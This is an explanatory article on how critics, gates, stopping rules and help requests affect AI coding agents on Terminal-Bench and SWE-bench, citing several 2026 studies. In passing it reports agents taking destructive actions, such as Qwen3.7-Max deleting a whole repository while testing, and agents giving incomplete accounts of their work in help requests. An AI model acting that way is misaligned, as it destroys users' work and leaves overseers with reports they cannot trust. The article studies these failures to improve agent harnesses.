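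|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +19.0 | +8.3 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +10.7 | +8.0 | +4.6 | +1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +11.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +9.5 | +17.9 | +6.9 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +3.6 | +1.2 | +3.4 | +9.2 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −1.2 | 0.0 | +17.2 | +3.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +7.1 | +7.1 | +13.8 | +11.5 |
| **Average** | **+6.9** | **+6.0** | **+6.6** | **+6.2** |

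The two designs are close in accuracy. Of the 17 designs, only early rejection and a critic with the full record of the agent's work never lowered a model's score on either benchmark. Much of the critics' average gain on SWE-bench came from Kimi. Without Kimi, the four critic designs gained between 1.9 and 4.8 points on average, while early rejection gained 6.7.

The argument from cost is stronger, because rejection raised the cost by at least 48%. But the other early gate, which asked the agent to run its work, gained 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench at 1.13 times the original cost and 4.1 points on SWE-bench at 1.20 times. The advice is therefore reasonable when a cheap critic is available but too strong otherwise. Without such a critic, an early gate is worth trying, since acting early raised the gain from rejection from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench.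 Gates that wait for the agent to finish can come too late, as Kimi reached them in only about half of its Terminal-Bench runs.

The experiment is too small to rank designs this close together. Each model's score comes from fewer than 100 runs per design, so a single run moves it by more than a point. If every run were a coin toss, the standard error would be seven or eight points for one model's gain and about three for the average gain of seven models. Many tasks are more predictable than a coin toss, which reduces the error, but a different choice of tasks could change the results further. A low starting score also makes every design look good. Qwen3.8-Max gained at least four points from all 17 designs on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because its runs without added checks were unlucky.

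Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, also found that checks near the end give better value. In their system, a check means generating several possible next actions and choosing the best. On all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 solved about 75.5% with no checks. Checking every step solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the original cost, while checking only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the original cost. The saving from checking fewer steps is therefore clearer than the gain in accuracy from checking.

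### What the checks found, missed and damaged

One Terminal-Bench task required a regular expression, or search pattern, that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 tested its pattern and declared the task done. The critic then tried the line `logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1`. The pattern found nothing because it required the address to come before the date. The agent's first repair failed on the same line, but a later one worked, and the pattern passed the benchmark's tests. In a run without added checks, MiniMax's pattern had passed all 39 of the model's own final tests but failed the benchmark's.

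In another run, an early rejection led MiniMax to find the same mistake without a critic. It wrote more tests, one of which put the date first. The rejection message contained no clue about the mistake, so the model could find it unaided but had stopped testing too soon.

Another task was to rewrite a COBOL program that updates account balances in Python. The old program served as an oracle, and Qwen3.7-Max's version matched it on the transactions that the agent tried. The critic entered a transaction record that was too short, which pushed a balance below zero. COBOL stored the balance in a field with no room for a sign:

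| Program | Stored balance | Length |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | `1999998820` | 10 characters |
| Python | `-1999998820` | 11 characters |

The extra sign broke the file's format. The agent reproduced the difference, removed the sign and passed. The critic had supplied one unusual input, and the oracle then exposed the error.

Checks can also damage finished work. In a third task, the agent had to set up a Git server that publishes the contents of two branches as web pages. After a gate prompted Kimi to recheck its work, it tested the server by uploading new text to both branches. The server worked, but Kimi left the test text in place and failed the task. Qwen3.7-Max, which had been told at the start to test its work, deleted the whole repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that published the pages, and the server Qwen rebuilt failed. An agent can avoid such damage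 by testing a copy, or by restoring the original state and checking it once more.

Some checks test the wrong thing. DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query. It cut the time from about four minutes to under a second, and after a reminder it confirmed that the results were unchanged. But the benchmark allowed the query to take at most 5% longer than a reference query, and in the final test it exceeded that limit, taking 0.82 seconds against 0.61 for the reference.

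### Visual work

Zhang and colleagues also created VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as building a spreadsheet, a playable game or a piece of simulated cloth. Human raters tried two versions of each product, one made with an added check and one without, without knowing which was which. Versions made with a critic had a win rate 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points higher than their loss rate. For the other layers, the difference was between −3.2 and +2.7 percentage points.

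Critics did better when they had to look at the rendered product, and when they saw only the agent's changes instead of the full record of its work. But much of the advantage of using a critic came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max. Its lead with a critic was 71 to 92 points, perhaps because its unchecked products often had obvious faults. Without that model, the average lead was 3.6 to 12.7 points.

### More rounds or more critics

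A harness can send the repaired work back to the critic for another round, or have several critics review the same version separately and give the agent all their findings at once. Zhang and colleagues tried both on Terminal-Bench.

| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
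| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The second round cost about $5 for each additional task solved. Going from two rounds to four cost about $32 per additional task, though the gain was so small that it could be due to chance. Going from one critic to four also cost about $5 per additional task. Four critics were cheaper than four rounds because the agent, which is usually the more expensive model, revised its work only once.

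Several critics can help even if they all use the same model, because they notice different faults. In Song's experiment, the findings of reviews by the same model overlapped by only 52.2%. More critics also raise more false alarms, since a single objection sends the work back. If each of four critics independently objected to 10% of correct work, 34% of that work would go back. The agent can dismiss these false alarms, but they can also lead it to break something. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

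### Would a critic help the strongest models?

None of the seven models comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and a critic has less to offer an agent that is usually right. Let p be the share of work that is correct before the review, f the share of wrong work that the review leads the agent to fix, and b the share of correct work that it leads the agent to break. The share of correct work then changes by

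(1 − p)f − pb

With f = 20% and b = 2%, an agent that is right 55% of the time gains 7.9 points, while one that is right 90% of the time gains 0.2 points.

Strong models have had mixed results when reviewing each other's work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and four Claude models, review one another's code, and none could tell correct code from incorrect code well enough to serve as the check. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of Codex's failed programs and broke 5 working ones, but Codex broke more of Claude's programs than it fixed.

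Xiang and colleagues' reviewers rewrote the code themselves without running it. The critic in Zhang and colleagues' study ran the work and left the repairs to the agent, which could reproduce the failure first. That may be why a cheap model could help more expensive ones. This explanation is unconfirmed because the study used only one critic model and always let it run code. The critic also had different instructions from the agents and started with a fresh conversation, so we can't tell how much using a different model contributed. The results are also somewhat uncertain because SWE-bench's flawed tests may have marked good repairs as failures.

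The value of an AI critic also depends on the cost of the next check. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) considers a case where the critic costs 5 units and a full set of tests costs 90. Ignoring the critic's mistakes, using it lowers the total cost if it makes the full tests unnecessary more than once in 18 reviews. If the full tests take only a few seconds, the harness may as well skip the critic and run them.

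### When to stop

Agents often keep working long after they have a correct solution. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved each version of the code that five models produced and later ran the benchmarks' tests on it. In the main experiments, 35% to 60% of the steps in a successful run typically came after the first correct version, and the agents used them mostly to check their work and read more of the project. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong one.

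An agent cannot see the hidden tests, so it cannot tell when it has reached its first correct version. It can stop when its own tests pass, but Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, found that the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests passed. They used about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models to work out what would have happened if the agents had stopped earlier. They then tried one rule, stopping once the same version had passed the agent's tests twice, on 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B. It cut the cost by 23% and solved 1.0 percentage point fewer tasks, although the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than two points. Stopping at the first pass saved slightly more but lost up to 3.9 points.

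The effect of stopping early depends on what the agent would have done next. With SWE-agent as the harness, the two-pass rule lowered the score by 2.8 points. The published figures imply that it stopped about 88 of every 100 runs. In about 35 of those, the agent would have gone on to change its code, and the changes would have fixed about three more solutions than they broke. With a simpler harness, the same model would have changed its code after only 10% of the stops, and the rule lowered the score by 0.3 points. DeepSeek V4-Flash's later changes broke more solutions than they fixed, so stopping it early raised its score by 0.9 points.

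The harness should apply the rule itself, because agents are poor judges of when to stop. After the agent's first passing test, Yang and colleagues asked it whether to submit, and it agreed only 6% to 7% of the time. A harness could stop the agent after two passes and then call a critic. On Terminal-Bench, a critic added 13% to 25% to the cost, about as much as the two-pass rule saved in a separate experiment. Neither study tested the combination, so a developer should first try it on recorded runs of their own agent.

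The harness also has to leave time for repairs. In one Terminal-Bench run, the critic correctly found that cancelled jobs did not clean up after themselves, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

### When to retry and when to ask a person

When a run is going badly, restarting from scratch is seldom the best use of the remaining budget. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 147,002 recorded runs. Using prediction models on the first 20,000 tokens of a run, they could partly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but could not predict which attempts at the same task would fail. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower cost than restarting in 216 of the 224 combinations of budget and stopping threshold they tried. They also cite an experiment in which restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6%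 to 66.8%, while restarting with the earlier edits raised it to 71.8%. When a check fails, the agent should therefore usually continue from its current version, using the failure message.

Repeating a step makes sense if the fault may be temporary, such as a dropped connection. Claude Code retries up to three times in such cases and then pauses. Osmani takes it as a sign of a stuck loop when the agent runs the same command a third time and the result hasn't changed.

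Other obstacles require a person. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models coding tasks that were solvable until the researchers added a fault, such as making the source files read-only. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent saw enough evidence to know this, usually within the first ten or so of its 80 steps. Still, 34.0% of the runs continued until the budget ran out. Giving agents a tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%. However, one model rarely used the tool, and some agents asked for help with faults that a retry would have fixed.

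A missing decision is harder to recognise than a missing permission, because the agent can guess and carry on. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Strong coding agents did badly because they misjudged when to ask, but training improved this judgement in a 32-billion-parameter model. A person may also need to follow some work from the start. Osmani watches an agent closely when its task involves security, finance or login code.

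A request for help should also give the other person enough information to continue the work. Agents in Chen and colleagues' study almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed. But in 35.7% of the requests, they only partly described what they had already done and which parts they had checked.
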